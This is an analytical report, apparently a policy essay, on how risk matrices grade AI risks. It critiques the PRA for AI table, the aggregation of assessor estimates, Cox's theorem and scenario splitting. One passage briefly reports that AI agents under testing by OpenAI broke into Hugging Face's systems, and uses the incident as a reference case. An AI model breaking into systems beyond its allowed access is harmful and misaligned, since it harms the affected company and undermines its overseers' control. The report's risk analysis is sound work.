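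But there are signs that the examples also pulled the answers down. Both medians are close to the 1 in 10 million on the list. People also use lightning as a byword for dangers that aren't worth worrying about. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* counts 136 UK newspaper articles that mention both Covid-19 vaccines and being "struck by lightning", and suggests that writers may have wanted to make rare side effects seem acceptable. It warns that comparing unrelated risks may not give people a more accurate idea of them.

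The lower medians are also hard to defend. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, which gives a roughly 1 in 1.3 million chance of an impact between the survey and 2100. That is more than ten times the median for extinction from all causes. The current asteroid risk is lower, because astronomers have found most near-Earth asteroids of that size and know of none on a collision course. But the respondents' figure also had to cover nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

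Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more general reason to distrust such small numbers. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so a full estimate has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone's reasons for dismissing extinction are wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if they are. The risk of extinction is then at least 1 in a million, which is 15 times the follow-up survey's median of 1 in 15 million. To justify an estimate as low as that median, a person would need much more confidence in their reasoning about the rest of the century than most people can have.

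None of this shows that 5% is correct. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the survey which change affected the answers. A cleaner test would use four groups, so that percentages and "1 in X" are each tested with and without the examples. It could also vary the examples, since a list of common events such as car accidents might produce much higher answers than a list with lightning and presidents.

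The ratio between the answers to the two questions hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the original survey and 50% in the follow-up. People seem to have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other threats, but almost no stable view of the absolute probability. This supports using comparisons to rank risks, but counts against using them to choose an absolute level. Twelve of the 16 examples in PRA for AI's likelihood table illustrate levels below 1%, and the same assessors might give higher ratings if the table used examples of more common events.

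### When there is no good precedent

Analysts prefer references from the same class of event, and some dangers have plenty of them. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's annual risk of death at 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. They add that many of the risks that matter, such as a war with North Korea, are unique and have no such class.

Counting past deaths from AI wouldn't give a reliable estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from those deaths, as analysts do with terrorist attacks, which are common enough to establish a trend. AI has caused far fewer deaths, and any trend would probably imply a very low probability of extinction. The trend would also be based on the systems that caused those deaths, whereas the worry is mostly about more capable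 ones.

Some real incidents now resemble the scenarios that assessors write. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An assessor who uses the break-in as a reference example has to decide whether to grade it by the harm it did or the harm it could have done.

Grading by the harm done ties the reference to something measurable. If the response and the lost work cost less than $10 million, the break-in falls below HSL-1. But that would rank it with an office burglary, which is hard to accept when luck may have greatly limited the harm. Grading by the possible harm avoids this, but the level then depends on what the assessor imagines. One assessor might consider only stolen data, while another might imagine tampered models spreading to thousands of companies.

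Nuclear regulators have assessed near misses for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency's seven-level event scale counts damage to a plant's safety systems even if no radiation escapes, but an event can't rise above level 3 on those grounds alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates the probability that an event would have damaged the reactor core, given the safeguards that still worked. It treats the event as a precursor to an accident if that probability was at least 1 in a million.

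The NRC's approach suits a risk matrix better because it includes the chance of harm in the likelihood. Suppose an assessor expects two similar break-ins a year across the industry and thinks each has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to $10 billion in damage. The probability of such a loss is about 0.4% a year, so the scenario is HSL-3 and LL-6. If the assessor instead rated the break-in HSL-3 for the damage it could have caused, and then used the likelihood of another break-in, the result would be HSL-3 and LL-8. LL-8 means a probability of at least 10%, far above the assessor's own estimate of 0.4% for the loss.

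The break-in is therefore most useful as evidence that AI agents can complete the first step of a larger attack. The severity should come from an event with a measured loss, such as NotPetya. One incident is also weak evidence of frequency. If a company has seen one break-in in a year, the usual 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 a year, a range of more than two likelihood levels for rare harms. Murphy and Matthews warn that people give recent or memorable incidents too much weight when judging risk, and an attack that made headlines around the world is an obvious candidate for this error.

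### When assessors disagree

Two assessors can use the same references and still choose different levels. PRA for AI recommends that a team do the assessment, using a procedure based on the Delphi method. Members make independent estimates, then compare their assumptions if the estimates differ widely. If well-justified estimates still differ after the discussion, the team uses the highest.

Making the first estimates independently helps keep people from anchoring on a colleague's number. The discussion can also uncover a route to harm that only one member has thought of. But it may not bring the members' estimates much closer together. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, debated threats to humanity for months. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports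 that few minds changed, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others. The experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A team with one typical member of each group would have to choose between LL-7 and LL-6, and under PRA for AI's rule it would report LL-7.

The argument for using the highest estimate is that underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it. If one of five assessors knows about a weakness that the others have missed, taking the median discards that person's higher estimate. Companies also have reasons to prefer a low rating. Murphy and Matthews note that a higher one may delay a launch or require spending on safeguards, and using the highest estimate counteracts that pressure.

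This biases the result upward, and the bias grows with the size of the team, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose estimate is much too high. The table below assumes that assessors are right on average on a logarithmic scale and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. In the middle column, the standard deviation of the errors is one likelihood level, or a factor of ten. In the last column, discussion has halved that standard deviation.

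| Team size | Typical overestimate without discussion | Typical overestimate after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | None | None |
| **2** | 3.7 times | 1.9 times |
| **3** | 7 times | 2.6 times |
| **5** | 15 times | 3.8 times |
| **10** | 35 times | 5.9 times |

Real assessors share some of their errors, which would slow the rise in the highest estimate as teams grow. If they all underestimate a risk for the same reason, choosing the highest estimate may even bring them closer to the truth. But AI researchers disagree enough for team size to matter. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 655 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. The median was 5%, the mean 14.4% and the standard deviation 22.2 percentage points. The middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 points,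 so at least a quarter of the researchers answered 19.9% or more.

That quarter would choose LL-8, while the median researcher would choose LL-7. If teams were drawn at random from the respondents and discussion changed nobody's mind, a team of three would report LL-8 at least 58% of the time, a team of five at least 76% and a team of ten at least 94%. A company that wanted a lower rating could appoint a smaller team. PRA for AI's report card lists the team's members, so a careful reader could notice the team's size, but the code for the type of assessment shows only whether an individual or a team did it.

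The mean of the probabilities is a better compromise. Suppose four assessors estimate a probability of 1 in 5,000 and the fifth estimates 1 in 25. The median is 1 in 5,000 (LL-5), the highest is 4% (LL-7) and the mean is about 0.8% (LL-6). The mean gives the fifth assessor a lot of influence, and it is the right probability for calculating expected harm if all five deserve equal trust. Unlike the highest estimate, it doesn't tend to rise as the team grows.

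The team should still record the highest estimate and the reason for it, since one assessor may be right and the other four wrong. Whoever decides on the system's release can then choose how much caution to apply. PRA for AI lists a detailed case study of a foundation model among its planned updates. If the case study included each assessor's estimates from before and after the discussion, readers could see how much the assessors disagreed and how far choosing the highest estimate raised the result.

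## How two bands become one risk level, and how the ranking goes wrong

Once a team has chosen a severity level and a likelihood level, a rule set by the matrix's designer determines the risk level. The rule may be a table that grades each pairing, or it may multiply or add the two level numbers. These methods can rank the same two risks differently, even when every assessor agrees on the levels.

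### Looking up, multiplying and adding

A lookup table lets the designer put any grade in any cell. The Australian Government uses one in its *Threshold assessment* for public-sector AI projects, in which officials grade nine kinds of risk, such as unfair discrimination and loss of privacy.

| | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Almost certain** | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
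| **Likely** | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **Possible** | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **Unlikely** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Rare** | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

If all nine risks are low, the agency can skip the full assessment. If any risk is medium or higher, the agency must do the full assessment or change the project until every risk is low. A severe harm is rated at least medium even when it is rare, so officials can't skip the full assessment on the grounds that the harm is improbable.

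Multiplying the two band numbers looks more scientific than using a lookup table, but it can rank risks wrongly because the numbers show only the order of the levels. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-level scales, the car's leak has an impact of 2 and a frequency of 3, for a score of 6. The plane's leak has an impact of 4 and a frequency of 1, for a score of 4. The car therefore ranks higher, although the plane leaks nearly eight times as much in a year (200 litres against 26). Krisper puts the car's yearly total at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week adds up to 26.

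Adding the levels instead gives both leaks a score of 5. A tie is still wrong, but it is better than the reverse order, and there is a mathematical reason for the improvement. Suppose both scales are logarithmic, so that each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, *k*. Severity level *i* then starts at s₀ × kⁱ and likelihood level *j* at p₀ × kʲ, where s₀ and p₀ are the starting values of the two scales. Multiplying the two gives the lowest expected harm in the cell:

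lowest expected harm = s₀ × p₀ × k^(i + j)

The levels appear only as a sum, so all cells with the same sum cover the same range of expected harm.

Even then, the sum is only approximate. With tenfold bands, each cell covers a hundredfold range of expected harm, so cells have overlapping ranges when their sums differ by one. If risks are spread evenly across their bands on a logarithmic scale, the risk with the higher sum is the smaller one in 1 of every 24 pairs whose sums differ by one. When the sums differ by two or more, the order is always right. Adding the levels with equal weight also requires both scales to have the same step. If severity rises a hundredfold per level and likelihood tenfold, each severity level has to count double.

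In the Council of Europe proposal by Leslie and colleagues, an assessor adds scores for the gravity of the harm, the number of people affected, and the likelihood, which is scored from 1 to 4. In the proposal's sample report, possible discrimination scores 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, which is a moderate risk, while a threat to someone's life or integrity scores 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, which is high. Leslie and colleagues justify adding the scores by saying that their categories are approximately logarithmic.

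The steps on the likelihood scale are probably not equal multiples. Its top two levels are "probable" and "highly probable". If "probable" means more than 50%, the top level can be at most twice as likely as the one below it, while the step from "improbable" to "possible" could be a factor of ten or a hundred. The gravity scale has no unit, so nobody can check whether its steps are equal multiples.

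*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) makes a different criticism of the proposal by Leslie and colleagues, which lets severity contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only 4 but doesn't explain that ratio beyond calling severity the "predominant factor" in human rights risk. The objection is fair, but the weighting depends equally on how much additional harm one point represents, which the proposal also leaves open. These gaps have limited effect because Leslie and colleagues use the total only in the provisional first stage. In the later impact assessment, severity comes first and probability has a secondary role at most.

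### Cox's rules for grading a matrix

The best-known critique of these tables is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the American risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox treats risk as probability multiplied by severity and examines how well a matrix can reproduce the ranking of those products. A post on the blog Eight to Late, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains the argument for non-mathematicians.

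Imagine a chart on which both quantities run from 0 to 1. A severity of 0.8 with a probability of 0.3 gives the same risk, 0.24, as a severity of 0.3 with a probability of 0.8. All the points with a risk of 0.24 form a curve that slopes downwards, while the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical. The curve therefore cuts through cells instead of running along their edges, and no matrix can give equal risks the same grade everywhere. Cox settles for three weaker conditions, with red as the highest grade and green as the lowest:

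- **Weak consistency:** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** A line that rises from a green cell to a red one passes through a cell of some other colour, so a small increase in probability and severity can't turn green into red.
- **Consistent colouring:** Equal risks have the same colour at the extremes. A cell is red if its risks are as large as those in other red cells and none is as small as a risk in a green cell, and the reverse holds for green. Cells that contain both kinds have an intermediate colour.

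Weak consistency alone rules out many tables, including the benefits office's small matrix from the start of this report. A 4% chance of losing €900,000 is "unlikely" and "moderate", which makes it a low risk. A 60% chance of losing €12,000 is "likely" and "moderate", which makes it a high one. The expected losses are €36,000 and €7,200, so the low risk has five times the expected loss of the high one. The office could fix this by changing the grade for "likely" and "moderate" from high to medium. Every high risk would then have an expected loss of at least €50,000, and every low risk would have a smaller one.

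Under Cox's conditions, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one, because the risks at the top of the green cell would be larger than those at the bottom of the red cell. The bottom row and left-hand column can't contain red cells either, because these bands start at zero and so include some negligible risks. The conditions allow only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours, in which the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the other three are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one possible colouring, with four red cells in the top right corner, and Krisper notes that a five-by-five matrix has two.

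The Australian matrix doesn't follow Cox's scheme. Five of its cells have a higher grade than the theorem permits. One is the cell for rare and severe harms, which the scheme would require to be low, letting an agency skip the full assessment for such a harm. If the matrix's bands were all equally wide and started at zero, it would still barely satisfy weak consistency, because the largest low risk and the smallest high risk would both be 0.16.

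The theorem leads to this result because it assumes that the lowest band extends to zero, but on a logarithmic scale the lowest band can have a floor above zero. In PRA for AI, an HSL-6 scenario in LL-1 has at least 5 expected deaths (500 million × 1 in 100 million), while an HSL-1 scenario in LL-7 has at most 2. A designer using a scale like this has no reason to make the whole bottom row green. Weak consistency is still a sensible test, and anyone who knows the limits of the bands can apply it with a calculator.

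### Matrices that rank worse than chance

A matrix can't rank two risks with the same grade, so using it to choose between them is no better than choosing at random. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, in some cases less than 10%. His most serious criticism is that a matrix can do worse than random choice when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms tend to be less probable.

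A matrix with two levels on each scale, divided at 0.5, is enough to show this. A risk is rated high if its probability and severity are both above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Suppose every risk on the list satisfies probability = 0.75 − severity.

| Severity | Probability | Risk (severity × probability) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| **0.2** | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
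| **0.3** | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| **0.4** | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| **0.6** | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| **0.7** | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every medium risk is smaller than every low one, along the whole line and not just at these six points. With a severity of *s*, the risk is s × (0.75 − s), which is above 0.125 when *s* is between 0.25 and 0.5, exactly the range the low cell covers, and below it otherwise. A manager who dealt with the medium risks first would get every comparison between the two grades wrong, while tossing a coin would get half of them right.

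Severity and likelihood are probably negatively correlated for AI risks. Chatbots give people wrong answers every day, whereas an AI system disabling a national power grid would be rare. But the correlation need not be linear, and how badly the matrix misranks risks depends on its shape. Researchers who built a matrix from real data on infections from blood transfusions confirmed that the problem exists but found that it was limited in practice.

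Some practitioners think Cox chose matrices that were easy to criticise. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that Cox's points apply to poorly designed matrices and that organisations hardly ever use a two-by-two matrix. He defends matrices mainly because they get people to discuss risks, which he considers sometimes more useful than the rating. Adding cells reduces the error but doesn't prevent it, even in a table with 54 cells.

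### An audit of PRA for AI's table

The workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues looks up the risk level in the table below. (The row for LL-0 is missing here because all its entries are 0.)

| | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LL-8** | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| **LL-7** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **LL-6** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **LL-5** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
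| **LL-4** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| **LL-3** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| **LL-2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| **LL-1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The four scenarios below show that this table can also put risks in exactly the wrong order.

| Scenario | Expected deaths | Levels | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **800 deaths with a probability of 11%** | 88 | HSL-3, LL-8 | 7 |
| **5 million deaths with a probability of 1 in 50,000** | 100 | HSL-5, LL-4 | 6 |
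| **1 million deaths with a probability of 1 in 5,000** | 200 | HSL-4, LL-5 | 5 |
| **3.3 million deaths with a probability of 1 in 11,000** | 300 | HSL-4, LL-4 | 4 |

These scenarios are hand-picked and lie near the edges of their bands, so they show what can happen rather than what usually does. A fairer test compares the middle of each cell. Multiplying the midpoints of a cell's severity and likelihood bands, taken on a logarithmic scale with the world's population as the upper limit of HSL-6, gives a typical number of expected deaths for each of the 48 cells. On this test, the table does well by the standards of risk matrices. Of the 1,029 pairs of cells with different risk levels, it puts only 11 in the wrong order, and no pair has a higher-level cell whose risks are all smaller than every risk in the lower-level cell.

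Wisakanto and colleagues present the table without a formula, but one simple rule reproduces most of it. Adding the severity and likelihood levels and subtracting 4, with results limited to the range from 0 to 9, gives the printed risk level in 33 of the 48 cells. In 13 of the other 15, the printed level is higher than the rule gives. All 13 are for scenarios with a probability below 1 in 1,000, and most are for high severity. The remaining two cells are one level lower than the rule gives. They are for the most probable harms at HSL-1 and HSL-2, where raising the probability from 2% to 90% leaves the risk level unchanged.

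Most of the upward corrections bring the table closer to a ranking by expected deaths. A plain sum gives a step in severity the same weight as a tenfold step in likelihood, but each severity step in PRA for AI is at least twentyfold, so severity should have more weight.

One cell that needed correcting still has the uncorrected sum. A scenario with HSL-3 and LL-8 has a risk level of 7 and between 70 and 40,000 expected deaths. A scenario with HSL-5 and LL-5 has a lower risk level, 6, but between 350 and 500,000 expected deaths. Going from HSL-3 to HSL-5 multiplies the minimum number of deaths by 5,000, while going from LL-8 to LL-5 divides the probability by 1,000, so the minimum expected deaths rise fivefold as the risk level falls. If risks are spread evenly across both cells on a logarithmic scale, the scenario with the lower risk level has more expected deaths about five times in six.

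Suppose one AI system has a 20% chance of causing an industrial accident with 1,000 deaths, and another has a 1 in 2,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic with 100 million deaths. The expected deaths are 200 and 50,000. PRA for AI gives the accident a 7 and the pandemic a 6. Raising the pandemic's cell to 7 would remove three of the table's 11 reversals without creating any new ones.

Risks with the same level can also differ enormously, which Cox calls range compression. The next table shows the lowest and highest expected deaths for the middle and upper levels.

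| Risk level | Lowest expected deaths | Highest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0.01 | 350 |
| **5** | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| **6** | 5 | 500,000 |
| **7** | 70 | 5 million |
| **8** | 4,000 | 82 million |

Each of these levels covers a range of at least 20,000 to 1, and the ranges overlap so much that a scenario with 100 expected deaths can have any level from 4 to 7. A company that reduced a scenario's expected deaths from 400,000 to 400 might see no change in its risk level. A change of one level is therefore weak evidence that a risk has grown or shrunk. Some of this imprecision is unavoidable when ten levels have to cover everything from a car crash to the end of humanity.

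### Whether the designers meant it

Expected deaths may be the wrong measure of risk, and a designer can have good reasons to deliberately rank one risk above another with more expected deaths. Many people consider one disaster with 10,000 deaths worse than 10,000 accidents with one death each, because a large disaster can also destroy the hospitals, courts and supply chains that survivors need. A matrix built on that view would rank severe but improbable harms higher than expected deaths alone would justify.

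That policy would raise the pandemic's risk level, so it can't explain why the level is lower. The opposite policy might explain it. An organisation could decide to deal with probable harms first, perhaps because it has better evidence about them or because they are likely to happen sooner. But the HSL-6 column doesn't fit that policy, because a scenario there with a probability of 1 in 50 million still has a risk level of 6.

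The two policies can be tested with one formula:

weight of a risk = probability × deaths^a

If *a* is 1, the weight equals the expected deaths. Values above 1 give large disasters more weight, and values below 1 give them less. With the same midpoints, *a* has to be below 0.77 for HSL-3 with LL-8 to outrank HSL-5 with LL-5. But the table also ranks HSL-6 with LL-1 (level 6) above HSL-5 with LL-3 (level 5), which requires *a* to be above 1.19, so no single value meets both conditions.

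Civilisation might never recover from 500 million deaths, which could reasonably justify a jump in the last column, HSL-6, but not giving a disaster with 100 million deaths less weight than its size implies. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves appeal to expected value when they discuss global catastrophes, arguing that even probabilities far below 1% can produce substantial expected harm. The designers most likely began with something close to a sum, raised the cells that looked too low and missed this one.

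The mistake is in only one of 54 cells, but it matters more than that because the report card shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. If the accident and the pandemic were in the same group, the card would show the accident's 7. Readers can find the pandemic in the workbook's second output, the Tallied Risk Matrix, which counts the scenarios in each cell. Printing the severity and likelihood levels beside every risk level on the card would save them the search.

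### Errors in published matrices

Reversals are also common in matrices that experts have held up as good practice. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (JPT, 2014) reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched an oil industry database and found 527 papers on risk matrices. After removing duplicates, they kept the 30 papers from 2000 or later that both recommended matrices and showed an example. Most of the papers they examined had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. The sample covers only one industry, but every paper in it recommended the method, so these matrices should be better than average.

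In 5 of the 30 papers, low scores stood for serious risks, and in the other 25, high scores did. This choice can change the ranking when the scores are multiplied. For example, one risk might have a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 2, and another might have 3 for both. On a five-point scale where 5 is worst, the products are 8 and 9, so the second risk ranks as worse. If the designer reverses the scale so that 1 is worst, the first risk's scores become 2 and 4, and the second's stay at 3 and 3. The products are still 8 and 9, but lower is now worse, so the first risk ranks as worse. Adding the scores avoids this problem, since the two risks tie either way.

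Thomas and his co-authors also varied the width of the bands and found that this changed the ranking under most scoring systems. Since there is no scientific method for choosing the bands, two companies with equally sensible tables can rank the same risks differently. Open-ended bands also hide large differences in severity. In a typical table with a top severity band of "above $20 million", a loss just over $20 million counts the same as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo oil spill.

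A top frequency band without an upper limit has the same effect. Krisper repeats an example from Cox based on MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the American military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both are in the highest frequency band, so the leak with the larger single spill gets the higher grade. But the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other leak.

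Krisper lists 24 problems with matrices. Some apply to risk assessment in general, such as forgetting an important factor or waiting years to learn whether a forecast was right, and he acknowledges that numerical methods share them. His strongest objections are about the information a matrix discards. For example, an assessor using PRA for AI may be unable to decide between HSL-4 and HSL-5 for severity and between LL-5 and LL-6 for likelihood. That leaves four possible cells, with risk levels of 5, 6, 6 and 7. The workbook accepts only one level, so the report card shows a 6 or a 7 that looks as certain as any other. Reporting "5 to 7" would be more honest and take up hardly any more space.

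Small differences of opinion at the edge of a band can also greatly change how much work is required. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, engineers add scores for severity, exposure and controllability. A total of 10 puts a component in the strictest class, D, and a total of 9 puts it in class C. According to Krisper, moving from D to C halves the development effort. Engineers can base the exposure score on either how often a dangerous situation occurs or how long it lasts, so they may be able to lower the class by switching between the two. Small differences can change the result near any threshold, including one based on exact probabilities, but a numerical estimate at least shows how close the case was to the threshold.

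### Caution or abolition

Krisper concludes that organisations should replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods, which work with ranges or probability distributions throughout. Cox instead recommends using matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments".

The evidence supports the milder position. The arithmetic proves that matrices can misrank risks, and the oil industry papers show that published ones often do. But neither Cox nor Krisper shows that organisations make worse decisions with matrices than without them. Nor did Thomas and his co-authors find any published study in which matrices improved decisions. Krisper describes the case for matrices as pure argument, though his own group's quantitative alternative did not yet have enough evidence that it worked either. Even a crude matrix might be better than letting the loudest person in a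 meeting decide how risks are ranked.

Nijs Jan Duijm, a Danish safety researcher, treats most of the faults as fixable design errors. *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015) discusses how to scale the bands and how the colours should follow from a stated definition of risk, including any extra aversion to major accidents. Leslie and colleagues cite him to support adding scores on logarithmic scales. His approach can't remove the overlap between cells that any grid has, but it can prevent the reversals that come from choosing grades by eye.

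For PRA for AI, this would mean publishing the rule behind the 54 cells and explaining every exception to it. If the designers want HSL-6 to carry extra weight, they can say how much, and others can argue about the number. They could also print the range of expected deaths beside each cell, which takes one multiplication for each end of the range. Comparing the ranges for HSL-3 with LL-8 and HSL-5 with LL-5 would show that the cell with more expected deaths has the lower risk level.

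## Why catastrophic and very unlikely harms strain the matrix

Raising the pandemic's cell from 6 to 7 would correct one ranking in PRA for AI's table, but two problems would remain. The table has no further levels to separate harms at its edges, and assessors reduce many possible outcomes to a few scenarios. Both problems are worst for harms that could kill millions of people.

### Nothing above level 9

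Three of the table's cells have the top risk level, 9. The smallest risk they cover is a 10% chance of 3.5 million deaths, or 350,000 expected deaths, and the largest is the certain death of everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people. A risk at the bottom of level 9 can therefore grow more than 20,000-fold without changing level. Level 8 covers a range almost as wide in proportion, but a level-8 risk that gets much worse can move up to level 9.

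A large reduction in risk can also leave the risk level unchanged. Suppose a company reduces the probability that its AI system causes human extinction from 90% to 2%, which prevents about 7.2 billion expected deaths. The risk level stays at 9, because HSL-6 is rated 9 in both LL-8 and LL-7. Reducing the probability further, from 2% to 0.9%, prevents only about 90 million expected deaths but lowers the risk level to 8.

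Because the scale stops at level 9, it can't distinguish among the worst risks. That may be good enough for deciding whether to release a system, if every level-9 risk is unacceptable. But Wisakanto and colleagues also want people to use the results to compare systems and judge how well safeguards work, and for the worst risks, both uses require telling level-9 risks apart.

The severity scale also has a ceiling. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction also rules out all future generations. Someone who counts only people alive today would say the second war is about 1% worse. Both wars would be HSL-6 in PRA for AI, as would a war that kills 7% of the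 population.

### The likelihoods without a row

LL-1 ends at 1 in 100 million, but LL-0 doesn't start until 1 in a trillion. The matrix has no row for the probabilities in between, which span a factor of 10,000. An HSL-6 harm with a probability of 1 in a billion therefore has no risk level, although it represents between 0.5 and 8 expected deaths. An assessor who rounds the probability up to LL-1 would report a substantial risk (level 6), while one who rounds it down to LL-0 would report none (level 0).

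The scores in the HSL-6 column, from LL-8 to LL-1, are 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 and 6. Four more rows would close the gap, and if the pattern continued, their scores would be 5, 5, 4 and 4.

Some real estimates fall in the gap. Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of about 1 in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact. PRA for AI uses a similar event, a dinosaur-killing asteroid, as an example of LL-1, but a probability of 1 in a billion would have no level. Wisakanto and colleagues mention aviation requirements for a probability of catastrophic failure below 1 in a billion per flight hour. The probability for an aircraft that barely meets this standard falls in the gap for a single hour, but if the aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the annual probability is about 3 in a million, or LL-3.

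The gap between LL-0 and the next level might be deliberate. The examples for LL-0 are "provably impossible" things and a perpetual motion machine, so the designers may have thought nobody could justify a probability below 1 in 100 million without something close to a proof. That would be a sensible rule for AI, but Wisakanto and colleagues don't state it. They say each level differs from the next by a factor of ten, which is wrong for LL-0.

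Whatever the reason for the gap, an HSL-6 scenario can't score between 1 and 5. Suppose an assessor of a translation app imagines that a mistranslated message starts a nuclear war, and puts the probability at 1 in 50 million. The scenario scores 6, the same as a 5% chance of an industrial accident with 1,000 deaths. The equal scores are defensible in terms of expected deaths, which are at least 10 for the war and 50 for the accident. But the assessor can check the 5% against accident records, while the 1 in 50 million may mean little more than "almost certainly not". Since the report card shows the highest level, the app gets at least a 6 overall.

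Philosophers call a more general version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which someone makes a claim with stakes so high that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to outweigh everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that a bigger possible disaster needs a lower probability to justify concern. It considers the objection that this principle would prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster were big enough. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

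This reply is a good one for AI as a whole, since the median AI researcher in the large survey described earlier gave a 5% probability of extinction or a similar disaster within 100 years. It doesn't cover every scenario in an assessor's log, because a narrow scenario can be extremely improbable even when the total risk is large. The assessor decides how narrow the scenarios are.

### Splitting and pooling scenarios

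Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of helping someone start a pandemic with 10 million deaths. Assessed as a single scenario, this is HSL-5 and LL-7, which gives a risk level of 8. Now suppose the assessor writes a separate scenario for each combination of five pathogens and five kinds of attacker. If the 25 combinations are equally likely and at most one can happen, each has a probability of 0.08%, which is LL-5. Each scenario then has a risk level of 6, and so does the group, because the report card shows only the highest level. Splitting the scenario lowers the risk level by two, although the system is as dangerous as before.

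Dividing a scenario by victims instead of by cause also lowers the rating. If the assessor divided the same pandemic by country and expected 400,000 deaths in each of 25 countries, each scenario would be HSL-4. Each would still have a 2% probability, because the countries suffer the same pandemic, but the level would fall from 8 to 7.

The earlier example assumed that the twelve routes to the same harm were independent, but their combined probability depends on how much they overlap. If a system could cause an HSL-5 disaster in a hundred ways, each with a 0.5% probability, every one would be LL-6 and score 7.

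| Relationship between the 100 scenarios | Probability that at least one happens | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| **They all happen together or not at all** | 0.5% | 7 |
| **They are independent** | 39% | 9 |
| **At most one can happen** | 50% | 9 |

The figure for independent scenarios is 1 − 0.995^100. In general, if the scenarios have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the total always lies between two limits:

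largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

When all the scenarios have the same severity, using the highest risk level among them amounts to using the lower limit on the probability that at least one happens. That limit is right only if the other scenarios never happen without the most probable one, which is a strange assumption for, say, a cyber attack on a bank and a mistake in a hospital.

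Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that averaging wouldn't dilute the most serious findings. If one scenario scores 9 and nine others score 1, the mean is 1.8, which would be a terrible summary of a system that might kill millions. But adding the probabilities of scenarios with similar severity also avoids dilution, because the sum is never lower than the highest single probability.

A better argument for using the maximum is that adding can count the same harm several times. PRA for AI's taxonomy deliberately lets its categories overlap, so one pandemic might appear under the system's knowledge of biology, its ability to plan and its access to the internet. If each category listed the same 2% risk, adding them would give 6%. The maximum understates the total risk instead, and by much more when there are many separate routes to harm. A card that showed both the maximum and the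 sum would let readers see how much the total depends on the overlap.

Readers who want a rough total can use the Tallied Risk Matrix. If it shows 100 scenarios at HSL-5 and LL-6, each has a probability between 0.1% and 1%. If they are independent, the probability that at least one happens is between 10% and 63%. But the count doesn't show which scenarios describe the same event, so readers would have to check the log to judge whether independence is plausible.

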